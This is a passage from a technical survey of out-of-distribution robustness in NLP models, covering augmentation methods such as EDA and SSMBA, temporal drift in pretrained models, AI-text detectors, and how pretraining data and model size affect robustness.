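In another case, OOD accuracy kept falling as models became better at detecting toxicity in ordinary online comments. The OOD test used comments that the researchers had altered with typing errors and distracting sentences.

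Awadalla and colleagues also found a piecewise pattern. On DROP, a question-answering dataset that often requires arithmetic, scores rose quickly only after models passed about 70 on SQuAD. A straight line fitted to weaker models would underestimate the OOD scores of models past such a turning point. Those models would seem to have effective robustness even if all models with the same ID score had the same OOD score.

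### Five robustness methods on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with five methods meant to improve robustness: EDA (easy data augmentation), which makes random word edits to the training examples; FreeLB; label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less certain; focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples; and an ensemble that pairs the model with a weaker one meant to learn known shortcuts.

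None of the methods helped consistently. In sentiment analysis, EDA raised accuracy on SST by 0.7 points but lowered it by 1.0 on DynaSent and 1.9 on SemEval, a set of tweets. In natural language inference, it lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 65.6% on MNLI itself and from 63.3% to 46.4% on WANLI. EDA edits text at random, which is risky in this task because deleting a single word, such as "not", can make the original label wrong.

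With EDA, accuracy on ContractNLI, a set of legal contracts, rose from 37.1% to 46.3%, but this is weak evidence that augmentation improved the model's reading of contracts. Two models that had never trained on the task also scored 46.3%, which is probably the score for giving every example the most common label.

FreeLB was the most successful method and improved scores on more than half of the datasets, usually by a small amount. Its largest gain was 6.1 points, on the altered toxic comments. But the paper's first version reports two scores for ordinary fine-tuning on that dataset, 57.5% and 50.7%, so a difference of 6 points may not mean much.

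That version has other inconsistencies. It lists identical toxicity scores with and without EDA, so readers can't tell from them whether augmentation helped. It also attributes the same T5 scores to the base model in one place and the large model in another. The abstract of the revised version, accepted at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, still concludes that the five methods offer no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

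### Fine-tuning and prompting in the same model

T5 and gpt-3.5-turbo differ in size and pretraining as well as in method of adaptation, so comparing them can't show that fine-tuning caused T5's poor results. In BOSS, Yuan and colleagues made a better comparison by testing T5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning on all the training data.

Fine-tuning raised T5-3B's score on 13 of the 15 OOD datasets. Accuracy rose from 33.6% to 51.1% on DynaSent and from 37.7% to 74.1% on SST. The two exceptions were ContractNLI and the altered toxic comments, where the zero-shot model seems to have given nearly every example the same label. T5-3B had little ability to follow instructions before fine-tuning, so it had more to gain than gpt-3.5-turbo. Even so, its results show that fine-tuning on one source can greatly improve accuracy on others.

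Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They pointed out that earlier studies had often compared small fine-tuned models with much larger prompted ones. They used the same models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples for both methods. They then tested the models on challenge datasets, which are designed to expose reliance on spurious correlations. Fine-tuning and in-context learning generalized similarly. Results for both varied widely and depended on model size and the number of examples.

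This is compatible with the loss of effective robustness in question answering. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on only a few examples, and the large decoders studied by Awadalla and colleagues were also most robust with few examples. Fine-tuning on a full dataset can make a model more specialised but may still raise its OOD accuracy. In-context learning is the safer choice when a capable model is available and labelled data are scarce. With plenty of labelled data, the better method depends on the task, and fine-tuning did clearly better on named-entity recognition in BOSS.

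### AI-text detectors in 2026

A fine-tuned encoder can still perform much worse out of distribution, as tests on detecting machine-written text show. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on four benchmarks: peer reviews from IntelLabs, the ten text domains of MAGE, the academic writing in FAID and the mixed texts of MIRAGE. Within each benchmark, RoBERTa roughly matched or beat the specialised detectors it was compared with. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that each fine-tuned version caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

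| Training benchmark | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

A high average measure can hide these failures. The detector trained on MIRAGE had a 92% chance of ranking a machine-written FAID text above a human one, but it caught only 4.2% of the machine-written texts at the strict threshold. It transferred much better to peer reviews, where it caught a larger share of machine-written text than on MIRAGE itself.

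RoBERTa's score fell more on a new subject than on text from new language models. On FAID's task of labelling texts as human, machine-written or mixed, it scored 93.7% on familiar material, 92.7% on text from unseen language models and 72.7% on essays from an English-language exam. After further fine-tuning on a small set of these essays, it scored 91.5% on them, so most of the original drop came from the essays being unfamiliar rather than harder.

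The detectors also remained confident when they were wrong. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten domains, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this with each domain held out. The detectors gave 60.4% of the human-written texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. On the 2020 benchmark, pretrained classifiers were better than older ones at becoming less confident on unfamiliar text, but that advantage doesn't guarantee reliable confidence scores.

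Adding labelled data from other sources didn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth, the best pooled detector did better on MIRAGE than any detector trained on a single other benchmark, but worse on FAID. A few examples from the new domain helped more. In the MAGE experiment, the original detectors caught an average of 58.8% of machine-written texts at the strict threshold. Combining them with detectors adapted on ten human-written and ten machine-written examples from the new domain raised this to 69.0%.

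## What happens to pretrained models as text ages?

A developer can sometimes keep a model within the domain of its training data, but can't stop the language of that domain from changing. Studies of how much this matters seem to disagree, partly because they measure different things:

- Perplexity on newer text measures how poorly a language model predicts the words.
- Deterioration is the fall in a fixed model's score from earlier test data to later test data.
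- The gain from newer training data is the difference, on a single test set, between a model trained on recent examples and one trained on old examples.

A model can avoid deterioration and still benefit from newer training data. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on tweets from 2014 to find names. Its F1 score was 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019, but a copy trained on tweets from 2018 scored 80.0 on the same 2019 tweets. The 2019 tweets were apparently easier, but training on 2014 tweets instead of 2018 tweets still lowered the score by 2.2 points. Deterioration corresponds to the source drop that Calderon and colleagues describe for changes of domain, and the gain from newer training data is close to their target drop.

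### How well language models predict newer text

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model assigns to each word. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer with 287 million parameters on text up to September 2017 and tested it on text from 2018 and 2019. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period.

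The outdated model's perplexity was higher than the comparison model's by 6% on one collection of news, 16% on another and 8% on scientific abstracts. The difference grew as the test text moved further from the training period. The comparison model had the most recent training data in the collection with the 16% difference, where 35% of its training documents came from the test period, compared with 6% in the other news collection.

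Predictions worsened fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and politics and sport changed faster than lifestyle topics. On words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", the outdated model's perplexity was 110, compared with 22 for all words. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document, but 76 the second time if the first appearance was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word.

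Lazaridou and colleagues trained a larger model, with 448 million parameters. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower overall, but the rate at which perplexity rose as the text got newer didn't change significantly. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text outperformed the larger, outdated one. Both models are tiny by current standards, though, and the larger has only 60% more parameters, so this is a limited test of scale.

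The effect on practical tasks depends on whether the model has to recall the answer or can read it in a supplied text. Models asked who held various government posts in 2019 were substantially less accurate the earlier their pretraining ended. When models could read the 2009 news articles they were asked about, one trained up to the end of 2008 and one trained up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 F1.

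Training the model further on new documents as they arrived helped more on some collections than on others. On scientific abstracts, the updated model overtook the comparison model. On the first news collection, updating removed only about a fifth of the difference in perplexity and made the model worse at predicting older text.

### Drift in web corpora

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three large web corpora used for pretraining, whose text begins in 2013 and ends between 2022 and 2025. Documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from that of 2013, as did the documents' average embedding, a vector representing their meaning. Over the whole period, the drift within one corpus was about as large as the distance between two of the corpora in 2013.

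Some of this drift comes from how the text was collected. Topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three corpora, began to cover many more websites. Machine-written text increased after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but most of the trends began well before that.

To measure the effect on models, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each corpus. If L(s, t) is the loss (average prediction error) on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

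ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting L(t, t) removes differences in how hard each year's text is to predict. Excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the distance between them. It was also larger when models were tested on text newer than their training text than when they were tested on older text. The researchers attribute this to the one-way direction of time. The results on new words suggest, more specifically, that it happens because recent text still mentions older people and events, while old text can't mention later ones. Deployed models always process text newer than their training text, so a test on older text will tend to underestimate the loss.

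A fixed model's score can also change with the date of the test material for reasons other than ageing. Thomas and colleagues gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 questions based on news articles from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on the later articles. Even the newest articles were more than five years old when GPT-5.6 came out, so the trend can't come from a lack of recent training data. But when the task was to match citations to scientific papers, both versions did worse on later papers.

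### Newer text or newer labels?

A developer with an ageing classifier can continue pretraining on recent unlabelled text or pay people to label recent examples. Luu and colleagues used GPT-2 to compare the two on eight tasks. They kept each test set fixed and changed the period of the training data, so their results measure the gain from newer data, not how much a model deteriorates as text ages.

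The table gives scores on the most recent test period. The first column of scores is for models trained on old labels only. The next two columns add continued pretraining on unlabelled text, first from the old period and then from the new one. The last column is for models trained on new labels without continued pretraining. Scores are F1, except for summarization, where they measure overlap with a reference summary.

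| Task and periods | Old labels | Old labels, old text | Old labels, new text | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's party, tweets (2015 → 2020) | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
| News publisher (2009–10 → 2015–16) | 52.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 88.2 |
| Framing of news (2009–10 → 2015–16) | 26.0 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| News summarization (2009–10 → 2015–16) | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Type of name, tweets (2014 → 2019) | 68.9 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
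| Type of scientific term (1980–99 → 2010–16) | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| AI conference (2009–11 → 2018–20) | 72.0 | 68.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Yelp star rating (2013 → 2019) | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 58.3 |

New labels gave the best score on six of the eight tasks. On the two tasks with the largest losses, new text recovered 2.4 of 29.6 points and 1.1 of 35.8. New text helped much more with scientific terms. But text from 1980 to 1999 helped almost as much there, so the benefit came from the additional scientific text rather than its recency.

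The date of the text clearly mattered for identifying which of two AI conferences had published a paper. But continued pretraining on the new text also lowered the score of the model with new labels, from 85.0 to 79.4, so the result is hard to interpret.

Ushio, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *Named Entity Recognition in Twitter*, also found little benefit from newer pretraining text. They took one language model pretrained on tweets up to 2019 and another pretrained on tweets up to 2021, and fine-tuned both to find names. On tweets from September 2020 to August 2021, the first model scored 64.3 and the second 64.2.

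More recent models still benefit from newer labels. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. Training on labelled examples from only the latest year gave, on average, 2.6 points higher accuracy on the following year than training on the same number sampled from all earlier years.

Some of the losses that Luu and colleagues measured have little to do with changes in language. In 2015, Republican politicians' tweets outnumbered Democrats' by more than two to one, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier that learned the 2015 ratio would predict Republican too often on 2020 tweets. The measured score of 48.4 is about what random guessing would achieve. The publisher data had equal numbers from each source in every period, so the loss on that data must have another cause.

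### Why some classifiers don't deteriorate

Agarwal and Nenkova chose tasks in which the correct label doesn't change over time. Their models found names in tweets, restored capital letters in New York Times sentences, sorted New York Times articles by subject, and classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained models on each time period and tested them on every later one.

The table compares RoBERTa with an LSTM that had no pretraining, not even of its word vectors. "Old data" gives the F1 scores of a model trained on the earliest period and tested first on the next period, then on the last. "Newer data" gives the F1 score of a model trained on the second-to-last period and tested on the last.

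| Task | LSTM, old data | LSTM, newer data | RoBERTa, old data | RoBERTa, newer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 21.8 → 10.1 | 23.9 | 67.5 → 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Capital letters | 89.0 → 86.0 | 88.2 | 97.5 → 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 41.6 → 37.7 | 59.7 | 69.9 → 73.9 | 78.9 |
| News subject area | 59.7 → 48.0 | 68.6 | 84.2 → 78.2 | 86.6 |

RoBERTa deteriorated significantly only in classifying news by subject area, and its scores on reviews significantly improved. Agarwal and Nenkova therefore concluded that deterioration isn't always a concern, although newer data helped on all four tasks. Luu and colleagues, who measured the gain from newer data, found that older data hurt performance on most tasks. The studies' findings differ partly because Luu and colleagues included a task where the balance of labels reversed. On similar tasks, the results mostly agree, since both studies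 found large effects in classifying news and smaller ones in tweets and reviews.

The comparison with the LSTM also shows how much pretraining may help. On the last period, the LSTM lost 13.8 points on names, 22.0 on reviews and 20.6 on news subject areas when trained on old data, while RoBERTa lost 2.2, 5.0 and 8.4. RoBERTa's losses on these three tasks are also smaller on the logit scale, so its higher scores don't fully explain the difference. Both models lost little on capital letters.

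RoBERTa differs from the LSTM in architecture as well as pretraining. Larger fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa generally deteriorated less than smaller ones, unlike the language models that Lazaridou and colleagues tested.

A more serious problem with treating this as robustness to the future is that RoBERTa's pretraining text overlaps in time with all the test periods, so the model had already been trained on text from years that were supposed to be new. Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that this matters much, because RoBERTa's performance on news deteriorated despite the overlap, while models based on older word representations improved on reviews written after their pretraining. But those comparisons involve different tasks and models, and only pretraining runs that vary the age of the corpus could isolate the effect of the overlap.

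A model can also get worse on only one class, which a single score may not show. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), a detector of machine-written text trained on data from 2010 got steadily worse at recognising human writing up to 2020, while its predictions for machine-written text stayed fairly stable. A method that adapts to new text during use stayed stable on human writing but did poorly on machine-written text.

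### Augmentation and self-labelling

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested whether two forms of augmentation make models more robust to changes in data over time. Mixup trains a model on blends of two examples and their labels, while the version of LISA they used blends examples that share a label. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on older text and tested it on newer text. Its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 70.4% at sorting HuffPost headlines by topic, and from 53.8% to 45.9% at identifying a scientific paper's field from its title.

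Mixup raised accuracy on the newer headlines to 71.2% but lowered it on paper titles to 45.1%. LISA lowered accuracy on headlines to 70.0% and raised it on titles to 47.8%. The gain from mixup is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. LISA's gain is larger, but training on the data in chronological order reached 50.3% on titles. Yao and colleagues chose datasets with clear performance losses over time, so there was plenty of room for improvement. They didn't test paraphrases or model-written examples, which might introduce more varied language than blending old examples does.

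Self-labelling is the nearest alternative. A model trained on old labelled data labels newer text, and a new model then trains on both sets. Like augmentation, this adds examples without human labels, but it requires real text from the later period, which ordinary augmentation doesn't.

Agarwal and Nenkova compared self-labelling with continued pretraining and new human labels. The table shows RoBERTa's average change in F1 relative to training only on the oldest data.

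| Task | Continued pretraining | Self-labelling | New human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | −0.8 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| Amazon reviews | +0.3 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| News subject area | −1.3 | +1.0 | +5.8 |

Self-labelling helped on all three tasks, but on news it recovered less than a fifth of the gain from human labels. On names it scored higher than training on new human labels alone, but the comparison is unfair because the self-labelled model trained on old human labels as well as new machine labels. Combining old and new human labels worked better than self-labelling.

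Ushio and colleagues repeated the method on their newer collection of tweets and found no gain. Adding about 88,000 self-labelled tweets from the test period lowered RoBERTa's score from 64.8 to 64.3. There was little to recover, since RoBERTa scored only 1.5 points higher when trained on a human-labelled set of the same size drawn from both periods.

The model also tended to repeat its mistakes. When it mislabelled a name in a test tweet, the most common label for that name in the self-labelled tweets was usually the same wrong one. Training on such examples reinforces the error. The correct label was usually the second most common, so a better way of selecting self-labelled examples might still help.

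## How much robustness does text augmentation add?

Many augmentation methods rewrite the text itself, unlike mixup and LISA. On new domains, the better of these methods typically raise accuracy by one or two points, while simple word edits often lower it. The gains that accompany pretraining are often much larger, although few studies compare the two directly.

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020) designed an augmentation method, SSMBA, for OOD robustness and tested it on domain shifts in reviews, natural language inference and translation.

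### How SSMBA works

SSMBA starts from the idea that the sentences people write are a small part of all possible word sequences. Ng and colleagues call this part a manifold. A few random edits may turn a sentence into one nobody would write, whereas a slightly rotated photograph still looks like a photograph. SSMBA therefore damages a sentence and has a masked language model repair it, which should produce a different but natural sentence.

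1. Train an ordinary model, the teacher, on the original examples.
2. Choose a share of the words in each example. Hide 80% of the chosen words, replace 10% with random words and leave 10% as they are.
3. Have a pretrained masked language model sample a word for each chosen position.
4. Keep the original label, or ask the teacher for a new one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each example has five new versions, then train a new model on the original and new examples together.

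To make each new example, the method corrupts the original text x by drawing x′ ~ q(x′ | x), then refills it by drawing x̂ ~ r(x̂ | x′).

SSMBA might hide "plot" and "gripping" in the positive film review from earlier, "The plot was gripping from start to finish." The language model could then return "The service was excellent from start to finish", which is still positive but reads like a restaurant review. It could also return "The story was dull from start to finish", which would make the original label wrong. A good teacher would label this version negative, or give it a soft label such as 90% negative and 10% positive. In Ng and colleagues' tests, soft labels worked best when the teacher was accurate, but labels from a poor teacher made the final model worse.

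### Results in new domains

Ng and colleagues trained each model on one domain at a time and tested it on all of them. The table gives average accuracy, with ID first and OOD second. The reviews come from ten Amazon product categories, four Amazon clothing categories, four Yelp cuisines, and the IMDb and SST-2 film datasets. The inference tests use the genres of MNLI. CBERT also refills hidden words, but it first fine-tunes BERT on the task so that the new words fit the label.

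| Training data | Recurrent network, reviews | Convolutional network, reviews | RoBERTa, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 70.16 → 66.17 | 71.68 → 67.63 | 84.29 → 80.61 |
| With word edits (EDA) | 67.56 → 63.55 | 69.13 → 65.65 | 83.44 → 80.34 |
| With CBERT | 70.17 → 66.57 | 71.65 → 67.49 | 84.24 → 80.34 |
| With back-translation | 70.64 → 66.53 | 71.77 → 67.89 | 84.24 → 80.99 |
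| With SSMBA | 70.96 → 67.31 | 72.11 → 68.33 | 85.71 → 82.44 |

SSMBA gave the best OOD score for all three models, with gains of 1.1, 0.7 and 1.8 points. It also raised their ID scores, so the generalization gap shrank by less than half a point for each model. On the logit scale, RoBERTa gained 0.11 in distribution and 0.12 out of distribution. Most of its improvement therefore looks like better overall task performance, with little effective robustness.

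EDA lowered every score in the table and was also unreliable on BOSS. But its effect varied between datasets, and on the film reviews it raised the convolutional network's OOD accuracy from 72.1% to 74.2%, almost as much as SSMBA did. Back-translation raised the OOD averages by only 0.3 or 0.4 points.

### Comparison with pretrained models

The 2020 benchmark used the same pair of film-review datasets, so its results are roughly comparable with SSMBA's. The table averages the two directions. The first four rows come from Ng and colleagues and the last four from the benchmark.

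| Model | Pretrained part | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | None | 90.7 | 71.9 |
| Recurrent network with SSMBA | None | 89.6 | 73.2 |
| Convolutional network | None | 92.9 | 72.1 |
| Convolutional network with SSMBA | None | 92.9 | 74.7 |
| LSTM on word2vec | Word vectors | 88.7 | 70.9 |
| Convolutional network on GloVe | Word vectors | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| BERT Large | Whole network | 93.3 | 88.5 |
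| RoBERTa | Whole network | 95.0 | 91.9 |

SSMBA added effective robustness here, since the convolutional network's OOD accuracy rose by 2.6 points while its ID accuracy stayed the same. But that gain is only about an eighth of the gap in OOD accuracy between the unaugmented network and RoBERTa. BERT Large had nearly the same ID accuracy as the augmented network but scored almost 14 points higher out of distribution.

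The two studies used different training set-ups and test samples. Ng and colleagues also started their networks with random word vectors, while the older networks in the 2020 benchmark had pretrained ones. Differences of a few points between the studies mean little, because even the simple bag-of-words model in the 2020 benchmark averaged 76.1% out of distribution, more than either augmented network. RoBERTa's advantage is much larger, since it beat the convolutional network with GloVe vectors by 11.4 points within the 2020 benchmark, although its architecture may explain some of that difference.

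### Does SSMBA pass on the benefits of pretraining?

SSMBA's refilling model is itself pretrained. For the reviews and inference pairs, Ng and colleagues used RoBERTa, which was trained on far more text than the task's training set. When it changes a film review into something like a restaurant review, it adds words that the small network would otherwise never be trained on. Some of SSMBA's benefit may therefore come from pretraining, passed on through the training data.

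Another of the study's tests fits this explanation. Ng and colleagues trained a convolutional network on reviews of baby products and varied the share of words that SSMBA corrupted. A share of 45% worked best, but even at 95% the network did better than it did without augmentation. At 95%, very little of the original review survives, so the new examples are mostly RoBERTa's text with the teacher's labels. This resembles self-labelling, except that a language model supplies the unlabelled text.

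Other results suggest that the gains don't come only from passing on pretraining. The refilling model's size made almost no difference. OOD accuracy rose by 0.73 points with an 82-million-parameter version and by 0.78 with both the 125-million and 355-million versions. In the inference tests, the model that gained 1.8 points was RoBERTa, the same model and size used for refilling. It already had that pretraining, although the new examples may have helped it keep or use what it had learned. Training the refilling model only on the task's own text would separate these effects, but Ng and colleagues didn't test this.

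### Simple augmentation of pretrained models

*EDA* (2019), which introduced word edits, warned that they might add little to pretrained models. *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (Longpre, Wang and DuBois, 2020) tested this on six datasets with EDA and back-translation. With 500 training examples, the better of the two methods raised BERT's average accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 0.1. In the original EDA experiments, which had a similar set-up, the gains with the same number of examples were 3.8 points for an LSTM and 2.1 for a convolutional network.

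The three researchers suggest that pretraining already gives a model the practice with varied wording that these methods offer. They looked at film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only after augmentation but RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words that appeared nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 for a hundred random reviews. All of these tests were in distribution, but if the explanation is right, augmentation should help a pretrained model in a new domain only when it adds language that was rare in pretraining.

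The 2019 MRQA shared task directly tested OOD robustness in question answering by giving participants six datasets for training and scoring their systems on others. In *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019) translated questions and passages into German and back. They added the results to the training data of XLNet, a transformer pretrained on much more text than BERT.

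None of the 12 reported versions of paraphrase augmentation improved XLNet's average F1 score on six datasets from outside the training set. The score was 68.1 without augmentation and between 65.6 and 67.5 with it. The lowest-scoring version paraphrased the most text and concentrated on questions that were difficult for the model. Paraphrasing can move or reword the answer, so the researchers had to find it again by string matching, which may have introduced errors.

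Changing the pretrained model helped more than augmentation. In the smaller versions of both models, replacing BERT with XLNet raised the OOD score from 58.0 to 61.2. The team left augmentation out of its final system and finished second. According to *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), the organisers' report, the top three systems all used XLNet.

*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared augmentation with the addition of real datasets. When BERT was trained only on Natural Questions, which pairs Google search queries with Wikipedia passages, 32.9% of its answers on six unseen datasets exactly matched the correct one. Augmentation lowered this share to 32.4%, while adding five other human-made datasets raised it to 42.7%. The paper describes the augmentation as EDA applied to the questions in its account of the experiment, but as question generation in its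 list of methods.

This comparison favours the real datasets because they are larger. According to the sizes that the second-placed MRQA team lists, they contain about four times as many examples as Natural Questions, whereas a single round of EDA only doubles the training set. The real datasets also cost much more to make. Even so, the score barely changed after augmentation, which suggests that the number of examples matters less than whether they bring new kinds of question and passage.

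The same study found the reverse order on images of digits. Adding a second real dataset raised average OOD accuracy from 46.0% to 47.4%, and adding images altered to be difficult for the model raised it to 53.2%. On natural language inference, EDA raised the average from 61.7% to 63.1%, but these were diagnostic tests that target particular weaknesses, so the result is only weak evidence of robustness to natural shift.

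### Tests on larger models

Recent studies of augmentation often lack a test that could show a gain in OOD robustness. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (Mayaleh and Mayaleh, 2026) found that EDA, back-translation and contextual word replacement all improved sentiment classifiers, but it used only IMDb data. The back-translated reviews had an average similarity of 0.9999 to the originals, so the gain from adding them may have come from extra training rather than new wording. *Use Random Selection for Now* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers across datasets, for example by training on tweets and testing on Yelp reviews, but it compared ways of choosing examples to show the language model that writes the new text. Its baselines also used augmentation, so the comparison can't show how much augmentation itself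 adds.

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) provide a more useful test in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*. They fine-tuned large commercial models on 10,000 of SNLI's caption-based examples, then replaced up to 500 examples per label with examples a language model had written. This kept the training set the same size, so any gain came from what the new examples contained.

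The table shows average accuracy. The standard OOD group includes MNLI, fact-checking and school science. The harder group contains the datasets on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%. People wrote some of these to fool models, so the standard group is closer to natural shift.

| Model and training | SNLI (ID) | Standard OOD | Harder OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 64.8 |
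| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| With short written examples | 92.5 | 83.3 | 58.8 |
| With long, complex written examples | 92.3 | 82.2 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted only | 82.4 | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 81.4 | 65.9 |
| With short written examples | 92.5 | 83.6 | 64.4 |
| With long, complex written examples | 92.6 | 83.5 | 68.7 |

The gains of 2 to 4 points on the standard group are larger than those from SSMBA. For GPT-4o-mini, though, the written examples mostly recovered the points lost in fine-tuning, and the final score was almost the same as with prompting alone. Half of the model's gain from short examples came from one dataset, SciTail, which covers school science. On the harder group, both models remained well below their prompted scores.

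Stacey and colleagues also fine-tuned DeBERTa-large, a much smaller pretrained model, on all of SNLI. It scored 79.5% on the standard group, about the same as the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini without written examples, so augmentation added more on these tests than switching to the larger model did. The larger model mattered far more on the harder group, where DeBERTa-large scored only 48.4%. The large models may have seen some of the test data in pretraining, which would exaggerate their advantage.

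### Where augmentation is most useful

The case for augmentation is strongest when a task has little labelled data and no suitable pretrained model. For example, Ng and colleagues trained a model without pretraining to translate German into Romansh, which has about 40,000 native speakers. They trained it mostly on legal text and tested it on blogs. Augmentation with SSMBA raised the BLEU score from 12.2 to 14.7, although the translations were still poor. In German-to-English translation, where the training data was over a million medical sentences, SSMBA raised the average score in other domains only from 10.2 to 10.7 and lowered the medical score by 2.1 points.

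In the experiment on baby-product reviews, SSMBA improved OOD accuracy at almost every training-set size from 25,000 examples down to 24. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports a related result for Arabic, with only 270 training sentences from one dialect. Its method, a form of adversarial training like FreeLB, did better on an unseen dialect than ordinary fine-tuning or random noise.

Augmentation also suits developers who need a small model for cost or speed. Training takes longer, about five times longer in Ng and colleagues' experiments, but the finished model costs no more to run. Augmentation also has more room to help when the training data are narrow. When Stacey and colleagues replaced SNLI with MNLI, which already covers several genres, the written examples helped only on the harder tests.

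A developer who knows the new domain in advance can ask for examples that resemble it, but in a test by Stacey and colleagues, such examples did no better than ones from unrelated domains. GPT-4o-mini scored 87.8% on one half of the MNLI test with text written for that half's genres, and 87.9% with text from unrelated domains. The targeted text came from an older language model, which may have limited its value, but its benefit was slightly larger on the other half of the test, whose genres it didn't cover.

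## What in pretraining produces the robustness?

Pretraining appears to add much more robustness than augmentation does, but several things changed at once between word vectors and RoBERTa. Models grew, their training text became larger and more varied, and they learned to predict words in context. Experiments that change one of these factors at a time give the strongest evidence that the choice of text improves robustness, and the weakest evidence that model size does.

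### Amount of text

In the 2020 benchmark, RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that RoBERTa was trained on more text. But models built on GloVe vectors were less robust than BERT, even though GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion. A large amount of text is therefore not enough, though it may still matter, because fixed word vectors can hold only limited information however much text they are trained on.

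RoBERTa's text was also more varied than BERT's. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists BERT's text as 76% Wikipedia and 24% books, and RoBERTa's as 90% web pages.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, made a cleaner comparison. They took versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and fine-tuned each on task datasets of different sizes. They then interpolated between the results to compare OOD scores at the same ID score. More pretraining text gave more effective robustness in natural language inference and sentiment analysis. In question answering, it made no difference on average, though it helped on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Even the largest of these amounts is smaller than BERT's corpus, so the experiment can't show whether robustness keeps growing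 over the trillions of tokens that developers now use.

### Model size

Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT didn't have smaller generalization gaps in the 2020 benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 24, and again compared them at the same in-distribution score. Larger models were more robust on average in sentiment analysis, but not in inference or question answering.

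On one pair of sentiment datasets, however, effective robustness fell as models got larger. When the researchers trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, the larger ones did better on SST-2 but no better on IMDb. IMDb reviews are much longer, and larger models were no better at handling the extra length. This may also explain why BERT Large gained so little on the same pair in the 2020 benchmark.

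Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined newer designs, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They compared each model's loss on general text, L_val, with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, L_test. The two followed a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test,

where E_val and E_test are the lowest losses a model could reach with that pretraining text, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curve plays the same role as the trend line in effective robustness. Larger models moved along it to lower losses on both axes, but they didn't leave it. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, barely shifted the curve, while changing the pretraining text shifted it a lot. The researchers think it unlikely that much larger models would behave differently,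 but they can't rule it out.

### Variety of text

Longpre and colleagues tested which kinds of text matter. They divided the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources, into nine groups and pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models, leaving a different group out each time. They then fine-tuned every model on Natural Questions and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets. The table shows how scores changed relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

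| Text removed | Share of corpus | Average | Biomedical questions | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
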